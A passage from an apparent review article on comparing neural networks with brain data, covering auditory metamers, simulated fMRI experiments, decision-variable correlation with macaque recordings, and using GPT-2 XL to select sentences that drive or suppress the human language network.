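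However, passing the test proves little. A network that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer would be the original sound. A layer that fails cannot account for recognition by itself, but the brain could still contain the same representation alongside others.

People might also have blind spots, which would make the networks' failures weaker evidence of a difference from brains. Researchers can't test this by generating metamers for people, because that requires full access to the brain's internal responses. Feather and colleagues doubt that such blind spots are unavoidable, since changes to training and design reduced them in networks.

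### Repeating brain experiments on networks

Controlled experiments have established how auditory cortex responds to certain kinds of sound, and researchers can run the same experiments on a network. One experiment uses quilted speech, made by cutting speech into short pieces and rearranging them. The rearrangement preserves basic acoustic features but makes the speech unintelligible, and the superior temporal gyrus (STG) responds less to quilted speech than to intelligible speech.

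*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports the same drop in a network called Topo-Omni, whose units lie on a simulated sheet of tissue. A speech-selective region of 340 units responded less to quilted speech than to all the other conditions. The effect was small (a d′ of −0.19, the difference relative to the spread of the responses) but very consistent across units. The significance test treats the units as independent, although neighbouring units in a topographic network tend to respond alike.

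*Signatures of the Auditory Cortex Reveal Discrepancies Across Speech Recognition Models* (2025) used simulated fMRI experiments to compare three kinds of speech model. Models trained to recognise parts of words, such as phonemes, reproduced the response patterns of auditory cortex better than self-supervised models or models trained on whole words. But self-supervised models such as HuBERT predicted activity in the STG well in Li and colleagues' encoding models. Both results could be right, because a regression can reweight a network's features so freely.

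Al-Tahan, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Topographic constraints shape brain-like component structure in auditory models*, show more directly what a test of response patterns can add. They trained versions of one auditory network with and without a penalty that encourages neighbouring units to respond alike. In encoding models of fMRI data, all versions scored almost identically at every depth.

The researchers then broke each network's responses down into components, which are response profiles that add up to the activity of many units. In the brain, some components respond mainly to speech and others to music or song. The researchers paired each network's components with 15 components from human ECoG, starting with the most strongly correlated pair. The topographic versions had components that matched the brain's more closely, but they had fewer of them, which can affect how well the pairs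 match by chance.

Simulated experiments can test only for effects that researchers have already found in the brain, and some of these are easy to reproduce. A network trained on speech will probably separate speech from scrambled sound, perhaps using a different cue than the superior temporal gyrus (STG) uses. The test is more demanding if training would not obviously produce the effect.

### Agreement picture by picture

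Grujičić's proposed test compares errors, but errors depend on how accurate each system is. A common measure of whether two observers make errors on the same items is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. If their accuracies differ by d, it cannot exceed

(1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

With a difference of 30 percentage points, the limit is 0.45, however closely the errors coincide.

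Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, avoid this by comparing how strongly each system's response to a picture indicates one category over another. For two categories, such as cats and dogs, they find the direction in each system's activity that best separates them. A picture's position along that direction is its decision variable, and they correlate these variables between the two systems.

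Suppose positive values mean "cat", and system A gives four pictures of cats the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. B gives them 2, 1, 4 and 3, and C gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. All three classify every picture correctly, but A's values have a correlation of 0.6 with B's and −1 with C's. Qian and colleagues calculate the correlation within each category, because otherwise any two accurate systems would appear to agree. They also correct for noise by splitting each system's neurons or units into halves and measuring how well the halves agree.

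The brain data came from two macaques that viewed 3,200 pictures in eight categories. The researchers used 100 neurons per animal from the inferior temporal cortex and V4, an earlier visual area, and compared them with the last layer before each network's output.

| Compared with the monkeys | Number | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each other | 2 | 0.57 |
| Networks trained on a standard set of photographs | 43 | 0.29 |
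| Networks with adversarial training | 9 | 0.27 |
| Networks trained on larger datasets | 13 | 0.24 |

Among the 43 standard networks, those that classified photographs more accurately tended to agree less with the monkeys (accuracy and agreement had a correlation of −0.70). Adversarial training, which had made metamers more recognisable to people, did not improve agreement with the monkeys. Metamers test whether a network ignores differences that matter to people, whereas comparing decision variables tests whether two systems order ordinary pictures in the same way.

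Decision variables leave out differences that do not affect the task, even if those differences dominate the RDM. They also connect the comparison to a decision, as Grujičić asks. But the monkeys only looked at the pictures and made no decisions. Qian and colleagues calculated what an ideal linear readout of the recorded neurons would decide, and the brain may read out its activity differently. They also averaged the responses over 50 presentations, so the method measures agreement across pictures, not on single trials.

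The value of 0.57 comes from one pair of monkeys. The value was 0.63 for V4 alone and 0.41 for the inferior temporal cortex alone. If a network's last layers correspond mainly to the inferior temporal cortex, 0.41 may be the fairer standard, and the gap between networks and monkeys may be smaller than it looks. The same calculation could be applied to spoken words, using "bark" and "park" instead of cats and dogs.

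### Sentences that raise or lower brain activity

All these tests compare a network with existing recordings or with people's judgements. Researchers can also use a network to choose new stimuli, then test whether the brain responds as predicted. *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) did this for the left-hemisphere part of the brain's language network, a group of frontal and temporal regions.

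Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. An encoding model fitted to their responses predicted the average response of the language network from layer 22 of GPT-2 XL. On held-out sentences, its predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

They then ran about 1.8 million other sentences through the model and selected the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest. The first group included "Turin loves me not, nor will" and the second included "We were sitting on the couch". Three new people read these sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. Compared with responses to the original sentences, responses to the first group were 85.7 per cent higher and responses to the second were 97.5 per cent lower.

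Four more people read the sentences grouped by type. The differences were in the same directions but smaller (12.9 per cent higher and 56.6 per cent lower), so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

Some of the confounds in earlier encoding studies cannot explain this result. The sentences were unrelated, so the model could not use shared passages to predict responses, and both the sentences and the readers were new. The selected sentences also had more extreme predicted responses than the sentences used to fit the model. The result is therefore stronger evidence than a high score on ordinary held-out sentences.

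This success still does not show that GPT-2 XL and the brain process sentences in the same way. The encoding model predicted one number per sentence, the overall strength of the response, and many different processes could produce the same number. Tuckute and colleagues found that improbable, ungrammatical and implausible sentences evoked stronger responses, so a much simpler model that ranked sentences by their probability might also have selected effective ones. BERT-large, which is bidirectional, also predicted responses to the original sentences well, so good predictions do not depend on GPT-2 XL's causal design.

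The researchers also altered random sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. In two people, this raised responses by 57 per cent but failed to lower them, probably because many altered sentences had become lists of words, which the encoding model had not been fitted to. The participants read everything rather than hearing it, so the experiment does not show whether a speech model could control responses to sound.

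### From brain similarity to concepts and behaviour

Interpretability researchers want to know which concepts a network uses, but they cannot determine this from an RDM alone. Grujičić gives the confusion between shape and texture as a real example. Some image-recognition networks rely heavily on texture where people rely on shape, yet in Storrs and colleagues' study such networks all matched the human inferior temporal cortex about equally well.

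Naming the features, as Shimizu and colleagues did for speech models, gets closer to an answer. But a feature can be present in a layer and match the brain without affecting the network's output. To test whether the network uses the feature, researchers would have to remove or change it and see whether the output changes.

High similarity to brain activity does not guarantee human-like behaviour either. Al-Tahan and colleagues built their topographic networks from CochResNet50 because it had predicted activity in auditory cortex most accurately in an earlier comparison. In the metamer experiment, however, CochResNet50 assigned words to sounds that people heard as noise.

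Training a network to match the brain can change its behaviour. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on recordings from the monkey inferior temporal cortex made networks harder to fool and made them behave more like people. This shows that brain data can be useful in training, as they are for brain-tuned speech models, but not that an ordinary network's similarity score predicts how it will behave.

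To test whether a brain-like network will also behave in ways people can anticipate, researchers would have to score many networks against the brain, use the scores to predict which ones will respond as people do to unfamiliar inputs, and then check those predictions. The comparison of 17 speech networks by Feather and colleagues comes close to such a test. Across auditory cortex as a whole, a network's score had almost no relationship with whether people could recognise its metamers.
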